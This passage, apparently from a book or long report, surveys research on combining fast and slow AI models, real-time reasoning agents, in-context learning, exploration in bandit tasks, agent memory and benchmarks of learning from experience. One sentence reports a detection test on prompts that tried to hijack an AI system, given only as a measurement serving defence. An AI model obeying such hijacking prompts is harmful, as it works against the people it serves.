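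A developer can combine a fast model and a slow one instead of choosing between them. *Bongard* cites a system in which a slower model plans and Jev carries out the steps on a phone's screen, which saves time and money but succeeds slightly less often. That system always uses the slow model to plan, but others call the slow model only when it seems necessary. SOFAI, which Grady Booch and colleagues described in 2021, has a monitor that chooses between a fast solver and a slow one for each problem, based on the fast solver's confidence and the resources that thinking is expected to use.

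Bailo tested whether the confidence of the new decision models is good enough for this kind of switch. In the game Doom, software described the situation as text every half second of game time, and a decision model chose a command such as attacking an enemy, collecting an item, opening a door or exploring. For the first part of the study, Bailo took 600 such choices from recorded games and counted a choice as right if it matched a rule-based program's. The reasoner was an open model, Qwen3.6, which had no time limit but could use at most 4,000 tokens.

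A switch of this kind needs confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of this separation is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the model was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. If a model's two right answers had confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 and its two wrong ones had 0.7 and 0.3, the right answer had the higher confidence in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

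AUROC and calibration are different properties. A model that is right 56% of the time and always states 0.56 is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, so a switch can't use its confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones. Halving every confidence of a well-calibrated model would ruin its calibration but leave its AUROC unchanged. Deußer and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.982 for Jev on a small set of 116 prompts, some of which tried to hijack an AI system. Jev ranked the prompts well, but it caught only half of the attacks at the usual cut-off of 0.5 because that cut-off was in the wrong place.

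In the Doom test, Bailo passed the 30% of decisions in which each fast model was least confident to the reasoner.

| Fast model | Accuracy alone | AUROC | Accuracy with 30% passed on | Gain over passing 30% at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, base version | 56% | 0.89 | 75% | 15 points |
| Laya-v3, trained on the game | 59% | 0.87 | 72% | 11 points |
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 59% | 0.77 | 67% | 5 points |
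| Kev 9B | 60% | 0.61 | 62% | −1 point |
| Strands Decider | 59% | 0.60 | 60% | −2 points |

The least accurate of the five candidates was the best partner for the reasoner. Its confidence was such a good guide to its mistakes that the combination came within a point of a perfect switch, which would have passed only the mistakes to the reasoner. With Kev 9B and Strands Decider, using confidence to choose what to pass on was no better than choosing at random.

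Passing 30% of base Laya's decisions to the reasoner raised overall accuracy by 19 points, to 75%. That is an average gain of about 63 points on the decisions passed on. With $10 at stake on each decision, thinking was therefore worth about $6.30 on one of these decisions and $1.30 on one picked at random. The reasoner got 69% when it answered everything, so thinking about the other 70% of decisions seems to have gained nothing, even ignoring the delay. The six-point difference could be chance, though.

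Without reasoning, the same large model scored 58% alone, and the gain over random passing fell from 15 points to 7. Almost all of its errors were picking up an item when it should have done something else, a mistake the small models also made.

Some of the result came from how Bailo selected the model and presented the options. Bailo picked base Laya and the 30% rate after seeing the results on these questions. To correct for this, Bailo split the games in half 500 times, each time choosing the model and rate on one half and measuring the gain on the other. The average gain over random passing was 13 points. The combination's advantage over the better of the two models alone was 5 points, with a wide margin of error that included zero. So the switch can match the reasoner with far fewer calls, but may not beat it.

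The order of the options also mattered. The game software always listed enemies first, then items, and the first option was correct for 41% of questions. When Bailo shuffled the options, Strands Decider's accuracy fell from 59% to 38% and base Laya's from 56% to 49%. Laya's AUROC dropped from 0.89 to 0.72, and its gain from the switch fell by half, to 7 points. The link between AUROC and gain held in both orders.

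Base Laya's confidence was also a fairly crude signal. It was high in fights and at doors, where Laya was usually right, and low when the right move was to leave or to collect something. Within each category, it separated right from wrong answers no better than chance. The differences between categories were enough here because Laya's accuracy ranged from 98% in fights to 0% at exits, but a fixed rule that called the reasoner in the weak categories might have done nearly as well.

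### Why no version finished the level

The reasoner wrote a median of 1,300 tokens per decision, far too many for a game that needs a decision every half second. For live play, Bailo therefore had the fast model make every decision and called the reasoner only when the fast model had been unsure three times in a row or kept repeating one command, when the player had stopped moving or had reached no new ground, or when several commands had failed. While the game kept running, the reasoner wrote a short thought and chose a plan, which overrode the fast model.

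None of the 33 three-minute games reached the exit, and only one came within four metres of it. The reasoner's thoughts show what went wrong. Bailo had told it that some doors need keys, and the text description listed closed doors without saying whether they were locked. In the main variants, a closed door stopped the reasoner's plan 25 times, and in 17 of these cases it concluded that it needed a key and went looking for one. The doors on the route were ordinary doors that needed no key. The reasoner could not have learned this by thinking longer, but it could have by trying the door. When Bailo removed the information about keys, the reasoner went back to collecting items.

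Delay made the plans worse. In the versions that had this information and stuck to their plans, a plan was typically based on information 9 to 29 seconds old when it took effect, and the reasoner was busy for 38% to 70% of the game. Sticking to a plan helped more than what the plan contained. When Bailo kept the same gate but replaced the reasoner with a fixed command to explore, the agent covered as much of the map as the full version and opened slightly more doors (9.7 against 8.0 per game), but it died more often (2.7 times against 1.3). With three games per version, the difference in deaths could be chance.

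### Thinking and acting in parallel

In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) present AgileThinker, a system that runs a planner and a quick model at the same time instead of switching between them. They tested it on *Snake*, the cooking game *Overcooked*, and *Freeway*, in which the player crosses a busy road. All three games move on at a fixed rate. The researchers measured time in tokens so that the results wouldn't depend on hardware, and the game advanced one step each time the agent had generated, say, 8,000 tokens. If the agent hadn't chosen an action by then, the game applied a default, such as carrying on in the same direction.

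The planning thread, a reasoning model, works on a long plan based on the game state at the time it started. The reactive thread starts near the end of each step, reads the latest state and whatever the planner has written so far, and chooses an action, so the plan can be useful before it is finished. With 8,000 tokens per step and 2,000 reserved for the reactive thread, the planner has written about 6,000 tokens when the reactive thread starts.

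In one game of *Snake*, a quick model on its own steered towards the nearest food and trapped the snake. A planner on its own identified the trap, but the snake hit a wall while the planner was still reasoning. AgileThinker's quick thread used the warning in the unfinished plan to steer towards safer food.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the quick model's average score fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50. When the researchers cut the time per step from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, the planner's score fell from 0.92 to 0.05, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.90 to 0.58. AgileThinker also kept its advantage when they measured time in real time instead of tokens.

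| Agent, in real time | *Freeway* | *Snake* | *Overcooked* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick model only | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Planner only | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| AgileThinker | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

"Real time" here means one step every six minutes, because DeepSeek's models needed about 0.047 seconds per token. The method shows that a quick model can use a slow one's unfinished reasoning, but six minutes per step is far too slow for driving a car. AgileThinker also has to run two models at once, and someone has to decide in advance how to split each step between them. The best share for the quick thread was about 5,000 tokens in *Freeway* and 2,000 in the other two games.

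### Training in games that do not wait

Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, argue that a fixed split can't be right, since the best amount of thinking changes from moment to moment. They trained a single model to choose for itself. Reinforcement learning normally takes place in environments that pause until the model has acted, so the model never learns that thinking takes time. Theirs don't pause. The loop has one setting, Δ, the number of tokens that the model can generate before the game moves on:

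1. The model starts to generate reasoning and an action from everything in its context.
2. The software waits until Δ tokens' worth of time has passed.
3. If the action is ready, the game carries it out. If not, the game moves on without one.
4. The software adds the reasoning so far and the new state of the game to the context, and the loop starts again.

A small Δ means high time pressure. With a very large Δ, the model always finishes in time, and the game in effect waits for it.

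The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on versions of *Frogger* and *Snake*, adding three techniques one after another. First, they trained it on games that kept moving while it reasoned. Next, they showed it each new state during its reasoning, instead of only after it acted, so that it could drop a plan if a car had moved. Finally, they tightened the time limit, Δ, from 1,600 tokens to its target in 16 stages. For a target of 50 tokens, each stage cut the limit by about a fifth.

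The table shows the reward on *Snake*, where 1 is the maximum. Each row adds one technique to the row above it.

| | Trained tasks, Δ = 200 | Δ = 100 | Δ = 50 | Unseen task, Δ = 200 | Δ = 100 | Δ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in games that wait | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| + games that keep moving | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| + new states during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
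| + gradually tighter limits | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Training in moving games made the largest difference at every speed. Seeing new states during reasoning helped mostly when the model had time to use them. Gradually tightening the limits helped most at higher speeds, probably because a model that starts under tight limits never discovers the strategies it could later learn to carry out faster. The measured benefit of each technique may depend on when the researchers added it.

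On average over both games, every method that reasoned lost reward when Δ fell from 400 tokens to 50, but by very different amounts.

| Method | Reward lost, trained tasks | Reward lost, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All three techniques | 18% | 31% |
| Fixed limit on reasoning before each action | 43% | 54% |
| AgileThinker | 60% | 52% |
| Trained in games that wait | at least 97% | at least 97% |

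AgileThinker's result here doesn't overturn the earlier one, because the two tests used different models and token limits. Schneider and colleagues ran it with a 4-billion-parameter model that had been trained in games that wait for the agent to act, and allowed at most 400 tokens per step. Wen and colleagues used DeepSeek's much larger models and allowed at least 4,000 tokens per step.

Agents can lose by thinking too long or by making bad moves. On the unseen *Frogger* task with Δ = 50, the model trained in games that wait lost every game because something hit it while it was still thinking. The model with a fixed limit always acted in time but lost 76% of its games through bad moves. The model trained with all three techniques won 69% of its games, lost 19% by waiting too long, and lost 12% through bad moves.

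Schneider and colleagues also trained a purely reactive model, which acted without reasoning. Time pressure did not affect it, but its rewards were low. The reasoning models trained under time limits matched or beat it even with 50 tokens per step. On trained tasks, the full method beat the reactive model by an average of 33%. The reactive model also lost more of its reward on unseen tasks (28%) than any of the reasoning methods did. So a little reasoning can be worth the delay even at high speed, but only if the model has learned to keep it short. Wen and colleagues' planner, which had no such training, did far worse under time pressure than a quick model.

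The evidence comes from one small model playing two simple games, with time counted in tokens. The method also requires developers to control the speed of the environment during training, which they can't do in the physical world.

### Fast decisions are not fast learning

All of these methods change how quickly a model acts or how it divides its time between thinking and acting, but none makes the model learn from outcomes once it is in use. Schneider and colleagues' agents learn from rewards only during training, over 640 rounds that change their weights. When a car hits the frog in a test game, nothing from that game carries over to the next. Bailo's gate comes a little closer because it reacts to failed commands and lack of progress, but its effect ends with the plan. The reasoner also made poor use of the feedback it got. After each of the 25 failures at a closed door, the game's report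 included a suggestion to open the door, but the reasoner chose to do so only once.

Deußer and colleagues saw the same weakness when they had Jev choose every action in text-based games. It finished 35% of the unseen household tasks in ALFWorld and 42% of 90 adventure games in TextWorld, and it often repeated actions that had no effect. Qwen3.8-27B, which also answered in a single pass, finished 54.5% and 51.1%, so the lack of written steps can't fully explain Jev's lower scores.

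A fast model gets more outcomes to learn from, but those outcomes help only if they change what it does next. Without the gate, base Laya made about 350 decisions per game of Doom, each in roughly 30 milliseconds, and stood still throughout all three games.

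## How a model adapts to feedback while it works

An agent adapts when it uses the results of its actions to improve what it does next. It can act quickly or think for a long time without adapting. *Rapid adaptation* means improving in this way within a few trials, with the model's weights unchanged. The improvement has to be measurable, usually by comparing the agent's later results with those of the same agent without the earlier experience.

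### From a result to better behaviour

Suppose an agent has to add up a customer's unpaid invoices every month. It requests them from the accounting software and reports a total that is too low. To do better next time, it has to get through five steps:

1. Get informative feedback. A reply of "wrong" would be little help, but "you counted 20 invoices and there are 63" is much better.
2. Work out the cause. Twenty is a suspiciously round number, so perhaps the software returns results in pages of 20.
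3. Revise its belief. It had assumed that one request returns everything, and that now looks unlikely.
4. Act on the new belief, by requesting the other three pages.
5. Keep the lesson for next month.

Any of these steps can fail. The typhoid doctor misread the cause, and Kahneman's fellow raters of officer candidates did not act on what they had learned. If the invoice agent loses the lesson when the session ends, it will make the same mistake next month.

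The agent deliberates mainly when it works out the cause. It might write that it received exactly 20 invoices, that software often splits long lists into pages, and that it should keep requesting pages until one has fewer than 20. This chain of thought starts from a fact the agent could not have found by thinking. Some adaptation needs no written steps. For example, seeing solved puzzles improved GPT-3's one-pass answers.

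### How a network with fixed weights can learn

If the weights don't change, something in the forward pass has to turn earlier examples into different behaviour. One explanation is that the model learned many kinds of text in training, and the examples only help it infer which kind it is reading. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* by giving GPT-3 the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". On its own, the last line could continue in many ways. After the other two, the text is probably a list of nationalities, and GPT-3's most likely next word is "Polish".

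Bayes' rule determines how fast such a belief should change. The odds after an example are the odds before it, multiplied by how much more likely the example is if the belief is true than if it is false. Suppose a model starts with a 1% belief that a text follows some unusual pattern, or odds of 1 to 99, and each example is twice as likely with the pattern as without it. The belief rises slowly at first, to 14% after four examples, then quickly, to 56% after seven and 91% after ten, and then levels off.

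Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a model that learns this way makes the best possible predictions once it has enough examples. The model must have fitted its training text perfectly, and the task must be among the patterns in that text. A list of examples doesn't look like ordinary writing, which makes the task harder to infer, so each example must also reveal enough about the task to outweigh this. They tested the idea on a small artificial dataset, and two different types of network learned in context. Larger networks learned better in context than smaller ones that predicted the training text equally well, which the theory doesn't explain.

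There is some evidence for the same pattern in a real language model. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 example questions with answers that fitted an unusual personality, such as a narcissist's. As the number of examples grew, the probability that the model answered the next question in character rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off. A Bayesian formula in which each extra example counts for slightly less than the one before predicted held-out results with a correlation of 0.98. The formula describes the model's behaviour well, but many kinds of internal computation could produce the same curve.

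The other explanation treats the examples as training data. Gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, repeatedly nudges the weights in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose the context says that 1 goes with 2 and 2 goes with 4, and asks what goes with 3. A simple program could assume that *y* = *Wx*, start from *W* = 0, and change *W* by

Δ*W* = (*η*/*N*) × Σ (*yᵢ* − *Wxᵢ*) *xᵢ*,

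where *N* is the number of examples and *η* sets the size of the step. With *η* = 0.4, the change is 0.2 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 2. So *W* is now 2, and the answer for 3 is 6.

An attention layer can get the same answer without storing *W*. It multiplies each example's answer by the product of that example's *x* and the question's *x*, adds up the results, and multiplies the sum by 0.2: 0.2 × (2×1×3 + 4×2×3) = 6. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proved that a simplified attention layer can always do one step of gradient descent on problems of this kind. When the researchers trained such a layer on random problems, it ended up with essentially the weights used in the proof. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent. The researchers expected their account to explain "a limited part of a complex process". *Transformers Learn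 to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers use a faster method on the same kind of problem, one that also takes account of how the slope of the error changes.

It is doubtful that full-size models work this way. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, pointed out that language models are sensitive to the order of examples, whereas plain gradient descent averages over all of them, so their order makes no difference. The hand-built attention layers would also need more than 99.99% of some sets of weights to be zero, which is far from true of LLaMa-7B. They found that LLaMa-7B gave different answers after reading examples than after training on them, and called the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent an open hypothesis.

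More recently, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) showed in *Learning without training* that running a transformer block with a context is mathematically the same as running it without the context after a small change to some of its weights. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended this to more realistic blocks and checked it on simple regression problems. The equivalence is exact, but it doesn't explain why the weight change tends to be helpful, since a useless context also has an equivalent weight change.

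The two explanations are compatible, since one describes what the network computes and the other describes how it might do so. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats them as complementary. But researchers have verified the mechanism only in small networks on simple problems, and they infer it from behaviour in large models. *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey from January 2026, still lists the mechanism as an open question.

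### A two-armed bandit by hand

Unlike a model given examples in a prompt, an agent has to choose its own actions, and those choices determine what it can learn. The simplest case is the *two-armed bandit*, named after slot machines. Each arm gives a reward with a fixed but unknown probability, and the agent's goal is to collect as many rewards as possible.

Suppose the agent starts with a uniform prior, meaning it treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely for each arm. It tries arm A once and fails, then tries arm B once and succeeds. The estimated success rate after *s* successes and *f* failures is (*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2), which gives 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B.

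A greedy agent always picks the arm with the higher estimate, so it picks B. If B now fails, its estimate falls only to 1/2, and the agent picks B again. B would have to fail four times in a row before its estimate (2/7) dropped below A's. The agent may therefore stop choosing A permanently because of one unlucky result.

*Thompson sampling* is a method that keeps testing the other arm. For each arm, it draws a success rate at random from the range of rates that are still plausible, weighted by their probability, and picks the arm with the higher draw. After one failure, the probability density of A's rate *a* is 2(1 − *a*). After one success, the chance that B's rate is below *a* is *a*². The chance that A's draw is higher is therefore

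∫₀¹ 2(1 − *a*) *a*² d*a* = 2(1/3 − 1/4) = 1/6.

So the agent still tries A about one time in six, which is the probability that A is the better arm. If B succeeded ten more times, this probability would fall to one in 91. The agent explores less as it becomes more certain which arm is better.

An agent that knew which arm was better and always used it would win, on average, one more time in every 30 tries than an agent that stayed with B. That is about 33 extra wins over a thousand tries, but less than one over five. Exploring means accepting fewer expected wins now for the chance of more later, so it makes sense only when enough tries are left.

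### Why language models explore too little

In *LLMs Are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) tested language models on bandits with up to 20 arms, described as coloured buttons. The models were mostly Google's Gemma2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights. Each had 50 presses and could see its earlier presses and rewards in its context. They compared the models with *UCB* (upper confidence bound), a standard method that gives each button a score equal to its average reward plus a bonus that shrinks as the agent tries the button more often.

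With ten buttons, the smallest model tried 40% of them and the two larger ones tried 65%. The models did nearly all of this exploring in the first ten presses, then stayed with the best button they had seen. Without a chain of thought, all three tried only 25%. With 20 buttons, even the largest model tried fewer than half.

The smallest model also tended to copy the most frequent action in its context, whatever its reward. When the researchers filled the context with repetitions of one action, it copied that action 96% of the time. The largest model did so only 14% of the time and became greedy instead.

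To find out whether the largest model understood the problem, the researchers asked it to write out the UCB method, calculate the score of every button and then choose. It identified the right button in 87% of its chains of thought according to the paper's text, though the paper's breakdown of the same decisions adds up to about 90%. In 64% of the cases where the calculation was right, the model pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried, and in only about a quarter did it press the one it had calculated to be right. The model had revised its belief correctly but often failed to act on it, which researchers call the *knowing-doing gap*.

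Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models with reinforcement learning on their own chains of thought, rewarding them for the payouts they won. The smallest model explored less after 10,000 updates, but after 30,000 it tried about 12% more of the buttons. It copied the most frequent action half as often when its context contained few repetitions, but still often copied it when there were many. Both models missed fewer payouts. The same training raised the smallest model's average result at tic-tac-toe against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 means winning every game.

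Simpler changes also worked well. Making the models try every button once before choosing freely improved results greatly, which showed that they could use information well once they had it. A bonus during training for pressing an untried button raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. Doubling the chain of thought during training from 256 to 512 tokens brought the smallest model up to the level of the next size. A model trained without any chain of thought barely matched the untrained model that used one.

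Reinforcement learning can make models explore less. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that training brought language models up to the level of UCB and Thompson sampling on bandit problems, but often by making them greedier. The trained models were more likely than the originals to settle early on a bad arm. When given no task, the small model Qwen3-4B explored 28.5% of an environment before it was trained on tasks and 18.8% afterward, according to *Look Before You Leap* (2026). One would expect this when the reward depends only on results, since trying something new usually lowers the score at first.

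Making a model's token choices more random does not help much either. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found that this mostly changes how the behaviour looks, while the model still learns slowly and chooses rigidly. Thompson sampling is also random, but its randomness depends on how uncertain the agent is about each arm.

### The same problems in newer models

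Gemma2 dates from 2024, and choosing among buttons is not much like real work, but newer models have similar difficulties on harder tasks. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents had 50 rounds to learn which of two other agents was better at a job. Most settled on one within the first few rounds, and in many runs they stayed with the worse one until the end.

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) measured what an agent knew separately from what it did. The agent managed an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks and could only infer problems such as port congestion or a failing supplier from weekly reports. Before each order, it had to write down what it believed. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 each noticed 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week.

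Their results differed much more, with scores from 0.62 to −0.23 on a scale where 0 is a simple rule that ignores the reports and 1 is a statistical program that reads the same reports and also knows the exact probabilities behind the simulation. Two of the models did worse than the simple rule, though they noticed problems slightly faster than the other two. They ran out of stock least often in weeks when they had identified a problem, but they seem to have paid more for protection than it was worth. A model can therefore overreact to a correct belief as well as underreact to it.

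Models may instead fail to act on their intention to explore. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose chemistry and biology experiments over ten rounds, with results taken from tables of experiments that scientists had already done. The models wrote about exploring in 92% of their chains of thought, but stating a stronger intention to explore was not associated with choosing more novel experiments. Their choices stayed closer to the experiments already in the context than those of almost every statistical method in the comparison. Reasoning slightly increased this tendency.

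The researchers also tested how the models revised their beliefs. A rational agent can't predict which way its next result will move its belief, because if it expected to become more confident, it should be more confident already. The models broke this rule by overreacting to new results, and their beliefs swung by far the most after the first round. This differs from the slow start in Bigelow and colleagues' experiment, where the examples had to overcome a strong prior against an odd personality.

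Schmied and colleagues' model calculated the right choice but then made a different one. Akke and colleagues think their models tried to explore but could not identify which experiments would be informative. Explicitly telling the models to explore changed nothing. Giving them a statistical tool that estimated the uncertainty of each option helped somewhat. Removing the list of past experiments from the context, so that the models could learn from the results only through the tool, helped most. The models then explored about as widely as Thompson sampling, though their final scores did not reliably improve.

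### Keeping lessons in the context or in notes

An agent can keep a lesson in three places: its raw context, written notes, or the model's weights.

The raw context is the simplest. It holds the exact error message and command that caused it, and a new result takes effect at the next step. But it is limited in length and normally disappears at the end of the session. It can also make the agent more likely to repeat earlier actions, as it did in Akke and colleagues' experiments.

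Notes are shorter and can outlast the session, but a person or a model has to write and maintain them. A common method is to have a model rewrite all its notes after every task. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that this method failed on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps such as email. After 60 rounds the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens, and the agent's score was 66.7%. In the next round the model condensed them to 122 tokens, and the score fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent got with no notes.

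Their own method, *ACE*, never rewrites the notes as a whole. The notes are a list of short entries, each with an identifier and counts of how often it has helped or misled the agent. One model plays three parts:

1. The Generator attempts a task with the current notes, and marks which entries were useful and which were misleading.
2. The Reflector reads the record of the attempt and works out what went right or wrong and why.
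3. The Curator turns these lessons into a few new or corrected entries.
4. Ordinary software, with no language model involved, merges the entries into the list and removes near-duplicates.

In the invoice example, the Reflector would identify that the agent had stopped after one page, and the Curator would add an entry about continuing to request pages until one is incomplete. The table shows the results with DeepSeek-V3.1. The AppWorld figure is an average of four success scores. In FiNER, the model labels terms in financial documents, and in Formula, it does financial calculations. "Answers" means the Reflector had access to the correct solutions.

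| Notes | AppWorld | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| Built on training tasks, with answers | 59.4 | 78.3 | 85.5 |
| Built on training tasks, without answers | 57.2 | 71.1 | 83.0 |
| Built during the test, without answers | 56.1 | 67.3 | 78.5 |

The last row is the closest to learning on the job, because the agent attempted each task before it learned from it. The method worked well on AppWorld, where code either runs or produces an error. On FiNER, where nothing in the task shows whether a label is correct, the agent did worse with the notes than without them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method depends critically on the quality of the feedback.

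Most of the improvement on AppWorld did not depend on the Reflector, a separate reflection step. With answers available, notes written without it in one pass through the training tasks raised the average score from 42.4 to 55.1. Adding the Reflector raised the average to 56.8, and also repeating the training tasks raised it to 59.4. Even without the Reflector, the model still has to reason to write useful notes.

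On AppWorld, ACE also needed only 357 practice attempts, compared with 1,434 for GEPA, a method that repeatedly improves a prompt. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) lets an agent improve both the notes and the procedure for writing them. The paper reports that this takes 4.8 times fewer attempts than ACE.

Outdated notes can be worse than no notes. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study in which an agent that only added to its notes scored 0.21 after the facts changed, against 0.31 for an agent with no memory. If the accounting software began returning 10 invoices per page, the invoice agent, relying on its old note, would see fewer than 20 on the first page, conclude that it had them all and stop. It would do better to check afresh. Agents should therefore record when a note applies and notice when it no longer does.

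### Putting lessons into the weights

Developers can also let a model's weights change while it is in use. In *online fine-tuning*, they keep training the model on the tasks it is given and their outcomes. In *test-time training*, the software runs a few training steps on the material at hand, such as a long document, before the model answers. Information stored in the weights takes up no room in the context, and the model doesn't have to look it up.

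Changing a model's weights to teach it something new can make it forget what it learned before. Suppose the program that learned *y* = 2*x* gets a new customer whose rule is *y* = 3*x*. Training moves *W* from 2 to 3, and the program is now wrong about the first customer. Notes could hold both rules with the customers' names. Russin and colleagues' small network forgot its first category in the same way when it learned the second. A large model has billions of weights, so new lessons overwrite old ones only partly. Mixing old examples into the new training reduces the forgetting, but each lesson then takes more computation.

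Training is also slow. Schmied and colleagues used 30,000 updates to make a small model somewhat better at choosing buttons, whereas a single error message in the context can change an agent's next action. Mistakes learned in training are harder to undo. Zhang and colleagues point out that people can read notes and delete an entry that is outdated, wrong or private, but can't easily do that with a lesson spread over many weights. Researchers disagree about whether agents need weight updates at all while they work.

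Training can instead teach a model to use notes better. Engram, a company founded in 2025, sells agents that it trains on a customer's information, according to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*. Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) reports the company's own tests on three collections of documents and data: the files of a fictional law firm, the sales database of a fictional office-supplies business, and Engram's internal workspace.

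A separate agent, built on Claude models, wrote the notes. Engram then trained a smaller open model (Qwen 3.8 27B or GLM-5.3-Flash) with reinforcement learning on practice questions about the same material. The reward combined accuracy with a penalty for using too many tokens. The model could read the notes and the original files but not change either. With the same notes, it was 7 to 20 percentage points more accurate on new questions than before training, and it also beat frontier models that had those notes. Engram estimates that training costs 5% to 30% as much as building the notes.

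The company has an interest in this result, and one of the three tests uses documents that nobody outside the company can check. The most useful finding is that the trained model still did better than an untrained one after edits to the notes amounting to 23 million tokens. It had probably learned habits, such as checking which of two documents is newer before trusting either, rather than the contents of particular notes. The training took place before the test, so the model's weights did not change while it worked, and it could get new facts only from the notes and files.

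## Tests of whether agents improve with experience

A model can score well without learning anything from experience, as Asawa (2026) points out in *Beyond Static Intelligence*. Suppose two systems each work through the same 40 tasks. System X averages 0.80 and system Y averages 0.70, so an ordinary ranking puts X first. Both then repeat the tasks with their history erased before each one. X still averages 0.80, while Y drops to 0.55. Experience therefore added 0.15 to Y's average and nothing to X's. A system's *gain* is its score with earlier experience minus its score without it.

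A score that rises during a run is weaker evidence of learning, because the later tasks may be easier. Comparing each task's score with its score in a reset run avoids this problem, since an easy task is easy in both runs. But the gain doesn't show what kind of experience helped. Y may have worked out a rule or remembered a fact that came up twice. The gain also doesn't show whether Y could have gotten the same 0.15 by thinking longer about each task.

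### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) measures gain with six sequences of tasks. The tasks in a sequence share a hidden structure that an agent can discover as it works but could not know from its training. Two or three experts reviewed each sequence to check that the work was realistic and that earlier tasks helped with later ones.

| Sequence | Tasks | What the agent can learn | Gain of Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
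|---|---|---|---|
| Sales forecasts | 12 | How demand for furniture grows in each store | 71% |
| Database questions | 40 | Obscure table and column names, and which prices are in cents | 25% |
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Which transmitters exist, including those silent at the moment | 24% |
| Bug fixes | 19 | Where the important code is and how to run its tests | 23% |
| Clinical studies | 20 | Which traits affect survival from an invented disease | 7% |
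| Poker | 120 | The fixed habits of three opponents | 3% |

In the database sequence, the agent can make up to 15 queries to explore the data before it answers each question. A right answer scores 1 minus the share of the 15 queries it used, and a wrong answer scores 0. An agent that remembers the right table and column might need one query (0.93), while one that doesn't might need three (0.80). Halfway through, the researchers add a new price column for electronics and leave the old one in place, so an agent that relies on its early notes will keep reading outdated prices.

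The six sequences use different scales, so the researchers divided each gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

System Y's normalised gain would be 0.15/0.45, or a third. The percentages in the table are normalised gains calculated from the published totals.

The researchers tested 12 combinations of a model and a method for keeping experience. The simplest method left the whole history in the context. With a notepad, the model wrote and updated its own notes. Mem0 extracted memories automatically and retrieved the ten most relevant at each step. ACE, designed by Zhang and colleagues, kept an itemised list of lessons. Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, worked in one long conversation and summarised the older parts as it grew.

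| Model | How it kept its experience | Normalised gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Whole history in the context | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Whole history in the context | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 14.6% | $27.20 |
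| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems. Their results clearly support this for ACE, which cost more than three times as much as plain context and gained less than half as much, but not for Mem0, which matched plain context on gain, although its final scores were somewhat lower. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad gained more than plain context (9.4% against 6.2%). The margins of error are often 5 points or more, and they understate the uncertainty because the researchers ran each system five times with its history but only once without it.

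A more capable model did not always gain more. The newer Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5% with plain context, less than Sonnet 4.6. In late November 2026, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard still listed only these 12 systems, although Snorkel AI ranks GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 on other tests. In the leaderboard's recalculated figures, GPT-5.4 gained more with Mem0 than with plain context (22.4% against 18.9%), which further weakens the case against memory systems.

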